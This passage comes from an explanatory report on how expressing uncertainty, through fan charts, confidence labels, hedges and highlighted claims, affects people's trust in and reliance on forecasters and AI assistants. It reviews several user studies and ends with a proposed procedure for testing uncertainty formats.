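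On average, seeing the error undid the whole effect of the bank's first forecast, and the updated forecast restored most of it. The next table shows how much the fan chart changed the gap between people's forecasts for the final year and the bank's, in percentage points, compared with a plain line. An asterisk marks differences that weren't statistically significant at the 5% level.

| When people forecast | Effect of a fan, both rounds | Effect of a fan, first round only |
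|---|---|---|
| After the bank's first forecast | 0.03 further away | 0.05 further away |
| After an error of any kind | 0.01 closer* | 0.02 further away* |
| After an unlucky error | 0.05 closer | no difference* |
| After a large unlucky error | 0.12 closer | 0.06 closer* |
| After a large unlucky error, with inflation too high | 0.25 closer | 0.15 closer |
| After the bank's updated forecast | 0.01 further away* | 0.04 further away* |

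Somebody who sees a fan in the first round may imagine one around the plain line in the second, which would make the two formats look more alike than they are. The first-round figures avoid this problem because nobody had yet seen the other format. The pattern held in that round, but the largest benefit fell from 0.25 points to 0.15. The full data also give about 0.15 if the analysis doesn't adjust for each person's tendency to stay close to the bank or stray from it, so the true benefit could well be nearer 0.15.

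### What the insurance is worth

McMahon and colleagues describe the fan chart as an insurance policy because it slightly reduces the bank's influence at first but protects the bank after a badly wrong forecast. They estimate that the protection is about five times as large as the initial loss, comparing 0.26 points with 0.05. The ratio would be about eight using their main results, 0.25 and 0.03, and about three using the first-round results.

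These ratios all compare a disadvantage that the bank always bears with a benefit that it gets only after the worst kind of error. Averaged over all the errors in the experiment, the fan made no clear difference. It is still worth having if a large upward miss does far more damage than several small ones. That is plausible for a central bank after the inflation of 2021 to 2023, and for an assistant whose worst mistakes could lead someone to lose their house or their health.

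The protection also disappeared once people saw the bank's updated forecast. Those who had seen fans were then no closer to it than those who had seen lines. But the researchers paid participants to keep reading the bank's forecasts. As McMahon and colleagues point out, real audiences may stop listening after a badly wrong forecast and never see the update. A format that keeps them listening would be more useful than these results suggest, but the experiment couldn't show whether fan charts do that.

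The game is also an imperfect guide for assistants because its bank deserved people's trust. The researchers generated the inflation figures from an economic model and gave the bank the best possible forecasts from the same model, so anyone who relied on the bank less after an error was usually making a mistake. A real forecaster who makes a large error may be using the wrong model. If an assistant is wrong about one planning rule because its information is out of date, it may be wrong about the next one too, and the homeowner would be right to trust it less.

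### Does the width of the fan matter?

After large unlucky errors in which inflation was too high, the 70% and 90% fans gave almost the same protection, at 0.24 and 0.26 points. McMahon and colleagues conclude that admitting uncertainty matters more for credibility than measuring it precisely. But across all unlucky errors, the 90% fan brought people about 0.11 points closer to the bank, while the 70% fan had no clear effect.

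Even if width made no difference to credibility, a badly calibrated range would still mislead anyone who used it to set a budget.

The fan's width did affect how much uncertainty people learned to expect. After the bank's first forecast, the 90% fan widened people's bounds by about 0.12 percentage points, while the 70% fan barely changed them. The instructions asked for bounds that would almost certainly contain inflation, but between 65% and 75% of people, depending on the stage and the year, gave bounds narrower than the 1.25-point range covered by the middle half of the past inflation figures.

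That is only a small improvement. If inflation followed a bell curve whose middle half covered 1.25 points, a 95% interval would be about 3.6 points wide. People who saw the 90% fan still gave bounds only about 1.1 points apart on average. The payment rule rewarded narrow bounds, which may explain part of this. Still, an assistant shouldn't expect a single chart to eliminate overconfidence. If a chart has room for two bands, as the loan payment chart does, the outer one should cover most of the probability.

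### Vaccines, icy roads and "unlikely" events

Outside economics, too, stating uncertainty first has reduced the loss of trust when a claim turned out wrong. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, a review, describes an experiment by Batteux and colleagues in which a government representative told people how well COVID-19 vaccines worked. People later saw evidence that the vaccines were less effective than they had been told. Trust generally fell, but it fell less among people whom the representative had initially told about the uncertainty. This is closer to an assistant's situation than an inflation forecast is, because the representative made a factual claim that turned out to be too optimistic.

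Joslyn and LeClerc (2012) studied how people respond to repeated errors in weather forecasts. Participants played the manager of a road maintenance company and decided each night whether to pay to salt the roads or risk a penalty if they iced over. As the forecasts became less accurate, people who saw only a predicted temperature became reluctant to act on them. The effect was smaller among people who also saw a numerical estimate of the uncertainty, and they trusted the forecasts more.

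The way an assistant words its uncertainty can affect how much people trust it after an error. Jenkins, Harris and Lark also tested how much credibility forecasters lose when an "unlikely" event occurs. Forecasters lost the least when they had given the prediction in numbers, either as a single figure or a range. This makes sense if many people take "unlikely" to mean that something won't happen. A homeowner who reads "you're unlikely to need permission" and then learns from the council that they do need it will probably conclude that the assistant was wrong. If the assistant had said there was about a 20% chance of needing permission, the homeowner could see that it had allowed for the possibility.

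### What happens when a chatbot is wrong

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) tested confidence labels on chatbot answers. The researchers, mostly from the University of Copenhagen and Meta, first interviewed eight Americans aged 16 to 29. They showed the interviewees designs in which a chatbot's answer about a medicine's side effects carried a label such as "high confidence" or "85%".

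All eight interviewees wanted to know how confident the chatbot was, but they disagreed about what its confidence meant. Some thought the percentage was the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One took high confidence to mean that the chatbot had already double-checked the answer, so they didn't need to check it again. Several people switched between meanings during a single interview.

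People who take "85% confident" to mean that 15 in every 100 such answers are wrong will expect an occasional mistake, but people who take it to mean "I've checked this" will see any mistake as a broken promise. The interviewees said they could accept a right answer with a low-confidence label, although they would find it confusing. They considered a wrong answer labelled "high confidence" much more serious, and one said they would probably stop using AI if they got one. Another said a low-confidence label would make a wrong answer easier to understand.

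Warren and colleagues next surveyed 1,000 US adults who used a chatbot at least once a month. About 81% had received a false or inaccurate answer in the previous 30 days. For health questions, 79% of respondents considered it important to know when a chatbot wasn't confident, compared with 42% for games and role-playing.

In the June 2025 experiment, 5,151 US adults each studied one screenshot of a chatbot conversation for at least 30 seconds. The chatbot answered one of three questions: how to care for a snake plant, how fast a block accelerates when pushed, or what dose of a blood-pressure drug doctors recommend. Half of the conditions used a correct answer and half an incorrect one, such as advice to water the snake plant every day.

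Some people saw only the answer. Others also saw one of these indicators:

- a label reading "high confidence" or "low confidence"
- the same information in a more prominent bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons showing the sources
- source icons with a sentence such as "Plant experts agree", or a warning to double-check

People rated the chatbot, learned whether its answer was right, and rated it again.

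Participants were poor at spotting errors. On a five-point accuracy scale, they rated right answers 3.78 on average and wrong ones 3.63. They rated answers 0.15 points higher when the chatbot expressed high confidence than when it expressed low confidence, so expressed confidence affected ratings about as much as correctness did. This is worrying because the researchers had assigned the confidence levels without regard to whether the answers were right. Trust was slightly higher with the plain confidence label or the source icons than with the percentage.

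These small differences in trust disappeared once people knew whether the answer was right. Among people who had seen an expression of confidence, trust rose by 0.45 points on the five-point scale when the answer was right and fell by 1.42 when it was wrong. Across the whole experiment, willingness to use the chatbot averaged 3.6 out of 5 after a right answer and 1.8 after a wrong one.

The stated level of confidence may still have made a difference. The main comparison was between kinds of confidence indicator, and each kind included both high and low versions. If high confidence makes an error look worse and low confidence makes it look better, averaging the two hides both effects.

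Warren and colleagues therefore analysed each confidence level separately. After the reveal, trust fell by an average of 0.57 points among people who had seen high confidence and 0.41 among those who had seen low confidence. These averages mix right and wrong answers, so they don't show how much trust a confident error loses. The better evidence is that the effect of confidence depended on whether the answer was right, which the researchers interpret as people judging confident errors more harshly. This interaction explained only about 0.1% of the variation in how trust changed, compared with about 46% for whether the answer was right.

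A larger fall in trust doesn't have to mean less trust at the end. High confidence made a better first impression, so trust started higher. Someone whose trust drops from 4 to 2 ends up at the same level as someone whose trust drops from 3.5 to 2.

Warren and colleagues suggest that it may be better for chatbots to err towards low confidence. The evidence for this is weak, and if an assistant gives 60% confidence to answers that are right 80% of the time, its users will reject or recheck many correct answers.

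### Why the two experiments differ

Fan charts helped the simulated central bank after its worst errors, while confidence labels helped the chatbot very little. The experiments differed in so many ways that both results can be right.

People in the Bank of England experiment had seen twelve years of the bank's forecasts before they saw the new error, so they already knew that the bank was usually close and sometimes missed. In the chatbot study, participants had only the screenshot to judge the chatbot by, so one wrong answer meant that it had been wrong every time they had seen it. Someone who uses an assistant daily has more evidence, although good recipes are little evidence that it understands planning law.

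The errors also differed. A forecast of 3% inflation is still some use if the figure turns out to be 4%, and the outcome may even lie within the fan. Advice to water a snake plant every day is no use, and it has no range that could include the right answer. The benefit of stating a range is therefore more likely to carry over to an assistant's estimate of what a loft conversion will cost than to its answer on whether the conversion needs permission.

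Payment may also have mattered. People in the inflation game earned more by continuing to use a good forecast, even if they were annoyed with the bank. The people rating screenshots had nothing to decide and little reason to study the label. Warren and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the effects smaller.

The two studies also measured different things. Anchoring is about behaviour, and a person can stay close to a forecast without trusting the forecaster if nothing better is available. Warren and colleagues asked people how much they would trust the chatbot's responses. A wrong answer should lower that rating even if the chatbot was honest about its doubts.

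Neither measure shows whether people believe the stated confidence, which can rise after an error. Suppose a user thinks there is a 50% chance that an assistant's percentages are calibrated, and a 50% chance that they are meaningless and the assistant is right half the time whatever it says. The assistant then gives a wrong answer. If it had said 85%, the chance that its percentages are calibrated should fall to

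0.15 / (0.15 + 0.50) = 23%

because a calibrated assistant would rarely be wrong at that level. If it had said 30%, the chance should rise to

0.70 / (0.70 + 0.50) = 58%

because a calibrated assistant would usually be wrong. In the second case the user has a reason to take the assistant's percentages more seriously, even though its answer was no good. A general question about trust can't separate these two judgements, so a developer should ask about them separately.

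### Answering after an error

None of these experiments tested an apology or an explanation from an assistant. The nearest evidence is the last stage of the Bank of England experiment, where an updated forecast brought most people back. That suggests an assistant should give a new estimate as soon as it learns the old one was wrong, instead of only apologizing.

Suppose it told the homeowner that there was an 80% chance of a bill between £40,000 and £60,000, and the builder has now quoted £68,000. It could write:

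> "That's above the range I gave you. I had put the chance of a bill over £60,000 at about 10%, so this could be bad luck, but I may have missed something. I assumed the roof was already high enough. Does the quote include raising it? If so, I'd now expect a final bill of £60,000 to £80,000, and it would be worth getting a second quote before you sign."

The assistant mentions the 10% only because its original range implied it. If it had promised £50,000 and given the odds only afterwards, it would be making an excuse. It asks about the roof because a miss like this may come from a bad assumption, which it can correct before the next estimate.

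A wrong fact needs a plainer reply. If the assistant said the loft didn't need permission and the council says it does, the assistant has no range to point back to. It should say that it was wrong, give the correct rule with its source, and name any other advice it based on the same mistake.

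## Testing whether users act on the stated uncertainty

A homeowner can understand that an assistant is 80% sure they don't need planning permission, trust that figure, and still not check with the council. A format for stating uncertainty succeeds if it leads people to accept more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones. People can prefer a format that makes them worse at this over one that makes them better.

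### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Users over-rely on an assistant when they accept its wrong answers, and under-rely on it when they reject its right ones. Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, of which 70 are right. When it states them plainly, users accept 90% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones. Hedging an answer with "I'm not sure, but" lowers both rates by 40 percentage points. The assistant could hedge every answer, or only the 30 it is least sure of, 20 of which are wrong.

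| Policy | Right answers accepted (of 70) | Wrong answers accepted (of 30) | Good decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 63 | 24 | 69 |
| Hedge on every answer | 35 | 12 | 53 |
| Hedge on the 30 least certain | 59 | 16 | 73 |

A good decision here means accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one. Hedging every answer halves over-reliance, but users reject 28 more right answers along with 12 more wrong ones. They are no better at telling the two apart, since the gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers is still 10 points. A developer who measured only over-reliance would miss this. The selective hedge widens the gap to 31 points, with users rejecting four more right answers and eight more wrong ones.

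The last column treats both mistakes as equally bad. If accepting a wrong answer is thirty times as bad as rejecting a right one, as it might be for the planning question, hedging every answer works better than either alternative. (For a question like that, the assistant should tell the homeowner to ring the council.) Developers should report both acceptance rates, because a single total hides the trade-off between them.

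### Hedges on medical questions

In *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues asked 404 people in the US eight hard yes-or-no medical questions. Everyone could search the web. One group had no AI, and the other three saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, adapted from real answers by Microsoft's Copilot. Four of the eight answers were wrong. One of the three groups saw plain answers. For the other two, half of the answers began with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems…").

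| Group | Same answer as the AI | Final answers correct | Willingness to use the AI (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | 81% | 64% | 3.25 |
| First-person hedges | 75% | 73% | 2.91 |
| Impersonal hedges | 78% | 68% | 3.36 |
| No AI | 58% | 74% | not asked |

Only the first-person hedges made a statistically significant difference compared with plain answers. They also made people less willing to use the system, which fits Gaertig and Simmons's finding that people give lower ratings to advisers who say they are "not sure". A developer who chose wording by the last column would have dropped the hedges that helped most.

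The first-person hedge is harder to explain. On hedged answers, the impersonal wording lowered agreement by 14 points and the first-person wording by only 6, which could be chance. But people in the first-person group also seem to have been warier of answers without hedges. When the AI was wrong and didn't hedge, they got 44% of the questions right, compared with 33% in the group that saw no hedges. Perhaps "I'm not sure" works partly as a warning about the assistant in general.

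Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random on right and wrong answers, so the hedges carried no information about which answers were right. They could still help by making people check. In the first-person group, people reported searching the web for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. The invented table leaves out checking, which is why hedging every answer did so badly in it.

How much a randomly placed hedge helps depends on how often the assistant is wrong. In the first-person group, a hedge raised people's accuracy by about 8 points when the assistant was wrong and lowered it by 3 when the assistant was right. At those rates, random hedging lowers overall accuracy once the assistant is right more than about 74% of the time. For the impersonal hedge, the figure is about 57%. These are rough numbers from an exploratory analysis, but they show why an assistant that is right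 nine times in ten needs to hedge more often when it is wrong than when it is right.

Hedging didn't eliminate over-reliance either. When the AI was wrong, people who saw a hedge got about half of the questions right, while people with no AI got 65%.

### What users think the assistant knows

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared models' confidence in their answers with readers' confidence in those answers. They took the models' confidence from token probabilities. In the main experiments, 301 people each read 40 answers and estimated the chance that each was right. Each cell gives the expected calibration error in percentage points, then the AUROC, where 0.5 means no ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

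| Model | Model's own confidence | Readers of its usual explanations | Readers when the wording matched its confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 10.4 / 0.75 | 26.4 / 0.59 | 15.0 / 0.69 |
| PaLM 2 | 15.4 / 0.75 | 29.1 / 0.60 | 22.5 / 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | 14.1 / 0.78 | 16.5 / 0.59 | 11.1 / 0.69 |

With the usual explanations, readers did only slightly better than chance, although the models had a fairly good signal, which was left out of the explanations. These models are old, and newer ones may explain their answers differently.

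Readers were more confident in an answer after a long explanation than a short one, and least confident when they saw only the answer and a statement of how sure the model was. The longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. A paragraph of fluent reasoning after "I'm not sure" may therefore make readers doubt the answer less.

This could help explain why hedges appear to have such a large effect in some experiments. In a simulated trivia task, *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on an answer 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% after "I'm pretty confident it's". In Kim and colleagues' study, participants agreed with more than 70% of the hedged answers they saw, but those answers came with a plausible explanation and links, as an assistant's hedged answers usually do. Testing phrases by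 themselves probably exaggerates their effect.

The last column of the table comes from a simulation. Readers saw a mixture of confident and doubtful wordings, and Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings where the wording matched the model's confidence. They also chose the cutoffs between low, medium and high confidence to get good results, although other cutoffs gave fairly similar ones.

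People judged the answers better but didn't make better decisions. On the multiple-choice questions, they also had to choose an answer themselves, and they were no more accurate when the wording matched the model's confidence. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. They could rely only on their own knowledge, whereas Kim and colleagues' participants could search the web. Knowing that an answer is doubtful is useful to the homeowner because they can call the council to check it.

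### Marking the doubtful parts

To see whether marking the doubtful parts of an answer helps, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested three displays on 192 people in the US, using medical questions of the same kind and again making half of the AI's answers wrong. One group saw no uncertainty, and each of the others saw one of these displays:

- words shaded red, and darker where the model had given the word a lower probability
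- a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with a percentage (the "relation" level)
- a single percentage for the whole answer, drawn as a bar

| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Clicked a link | Searched the web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 52% | 56% | 34% |
| Words | 89% | 57% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Relations | 82% | 52% | 32% | 25% |
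| Whole answer | 77% | 55% | no clear change | no clear change |

Shading words raised overall agreement with the answers from 67% to 73%, by about the same amount for right and wrong answers. Hedging everything would have the opposite effect. With shading, people rejected fewer right answers but accepted more wrong ones, and they got no better at spotting errors. Perhaps they took the many unshaded words as reassurance.

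The relation diagram reduced outside checking without changing agreement. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people treated the diagram itself as a check. Some of the skipped searches may have been unnecessary, since people who saw the diagram searched the web for 34% of the wrong answers but only 16% of the right ones. Still, the diagram did not improve final accuracy, which was between 62% and 66% in every group, with no significant differences.

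The experiment can't show that detail itself is harmful. The displays differed in design as well as in detail. The researchers also deliberately used the kind of overconfident estimates that current models produce, so someone who followed them perfectly would still have made many mistakes.

Marking a specific claim and explaining what might be wrong with it is a more promising approach. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 18 people to each check two long AI-written texts before passing them to a teammate, with a limit of five checks per text. In one text, a label beside each sentence rated its support as low, medium or high. For the other, the U-Lens tool ranked the most doubtful claims, explained the doubt and suggested how to check each one.

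People took 22 minutes with U-Lens and 29 with the sentence labels. On average, they wasted 0.1 of their five checks on claims without errors when using U-Lens, compared with 1.8 when using the labels. Their verdicts on the claims they checked were right 73% of the time with U-Lens and 63% with the labels, but with so few people, that difference could be due to chance.

U-Lens also made people pay less attention to the text it didn't mark. One participant admitted to not reading the unmarked text very carefully, and another said there was "no way" they would check a sentence the tool hadn't marked. If the assistant marks two doubtful claims in the loft plan, the homeowner may stop looking for a third. A test of such marks should count the errors that users miss in the unmarked text.

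### When users are satisfied and wrong

*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that an assistant's questions can have a side effect. In the study, 180 people each did three everyday tasks, such as choosing a flat or planning a trip. In two of the three, the assistant's recommendation broke a requirement the person had been given. Half of the participants first answered two questions from the assistant about their preferences.

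Those who answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time reviewing the recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including faulty ones. They were more likely to miss faults in the parts of the task that the questions had covered. General trust in the assistant didn't change, so a survey of trust or satisfaction would not have revealed the problem.

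The assistant should still ask the homeowner how high the loft is. But once it has the answer, it should state what it still doesn't know, since the homeowner may now assume it has accounted for everything.

### Whether people stop noticing

Research on security warnings has found that people pay less attention to ones they see repeatedly, so a warning that works at first may later stop working. The same is probably true of the standing notice that an assistant "can make mistakes", though there is little direct evidence.

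The survey in *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) didn't measure "banner blindness," which Todkar blames for the weakness of AI disclaimers. In one sitting, 52 people rated about ten short texts each, some with a disclaimer and some without. For texts about AI, people rated the disclaimer's influence on them at 3.11 out of 5 when it was a banner at the top, and at 3.12 when there was no disclaimer. A difference of 0.01 is not evidence of an effect, and a test of habituation would have to compare people's early responses with their later ones. Asking users whether a warning affected them is also a poor way to measure its effect, since people reported moderate influence even when there was no disclaimer.

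*Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) came much closer to ordinary use. For two weeks, 45 frequent chatbot users had a browser tool that flagged problems in their own conversations, such as overconfidence and possible false facts. Nearly all said they had become more aware of the risks, but they didn't necessarily behave in visibly different ways. The flags came from a separate program and covered much more than uncertainty, so the study doesn't settle whether people would come to ignore an assistant's own hedges. Two weeks is also a short test, since people may use an assistant every day for years.

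Repetition could even help, as it did for the bus passengers in Fernandes and colleagues' experiment, who had a useful display and feedback on every choice. But someone whose assistant hedges every answer learns nothing from the hedges and can sensibly ignore them. So the effect of repetition probably depends on whether the hedges predict errors and whether users find out which answers were wrong.

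### How to run the test

A developer could combine the best features of these experiments in one procedure:

1. Choose questions with known answers that participants can't answer alone but can check. When Zheng and colleagues piloted their tasks on 21 people, six noticed a broken requirement and only one noticed a factual error. If almost nobody can find the errors, every format will look equally bad. Include some estimates, such as whether £65,000 would have covered a loft conversion whose final bill is known.
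2. Fix the model's calibration. Store the answers in advance and select them so that the stated confidence is accurate. For instance, use 20 answers at 90%, of which 18 are right, and 20 at 50%, of which 10 are right.
3. Vary only the format. Every group should see the same answers at about the same length, because length alone changes confidence. Add one group that sees plain answers and another that has no assistant.
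4. Include enough wrong answers. Detecting a fall from 50% to 40% in the share of wrong answers that people accept takes about 385 judgements of wrong answers per group, for the usual 80% chance of finding a real effect. With an assistant that is wrong one time in ten, that means 3,850 answers. The 40 answers in step 2 include 12 wrong ones, so 33 people per group would be enough if all their judgements were independent. They aren't, because some people accept nearly everything, so the real number is higher.
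5. Measure decisions and checking. Let people accept an answer, reject it or check it, and make checking cost them a little time or money. Record what they do instead of asking them. Kim and colleagues' participants clicked a link for about a third of the questions but reported relying on the links for about two thirds. The setting matters too. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that people clicked on sources 64% of the time in sessions where they thought aloud, but 26% of the time in an online experiment.
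6. Repeat the test over several weeks, and tell people how some of the answers turned out. If they treat 90% and 50% answers differently in the first session but alike in the last, they have stopped using the figures.
7. Report the results by numeracy, using a short maths test at the start. Villavicencio and colleagues recruited people with degrees, and an average over such a group could hide a format that misleads everyone else.

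The developer should keep results for right and wrong answers separate. They can then work out how well a format would perform at the assistant's real error rate, which probably differs from the error rate in the test.

The developer could then show the best format from this test to a random share of real users and count how often they open a source or ask a follow-up question. It could also grade a sample of the answers to see whether users check wrong answers more often than correct ones. It shouldn't plant wrong answers in real conversations.

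### Misread, ignored or distrusted

If the test shows that people accept answers marked 50% as often as those marked 90%, they may have misunderstood the figure, paid no attention to it or not believed it. Each problem needs a different remedy. Acceptance rates alone can't show which explanation is right, so the developer also has to ask people what figure they saw, what they thought it meant and how likely they think the answer is to be right.

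| Failure | Measurement that reveals it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misread | The user's explanation of the figure | They remember "90%" but think it is the share of the answer that is accurate |
| Ignored | Recall of the figure, and the difference in acceptance and checking between 90% and 50% answers | They can't remember a figure, or they remember it and check both kinds equally often |
| Distrusted | The user's own estimate, compared with the stated one | They explain "90%" correctly but put the chance at 60% |

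To test whether users understand a range, the developer should ask them for amounts. Savelli and Joslyn did this and found that people misread their temperature intervals. They would probably have missed the mistake if they had instead asked whether the forecast was clear.

Users can also pass all of these checks and still decide badly because they have no better answer available, as happened with Steyvers and colleagues' participants. The group without an assistant helps identify this case. If that group gets most of the questions wrong even when its members can look things up, showing users a clearer percentage won't fix the problem.

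Asking these questions after every answer would make people look at the figure more than they normally do. It is safer to ask them only in the last session, or to ask only a random part of each group.
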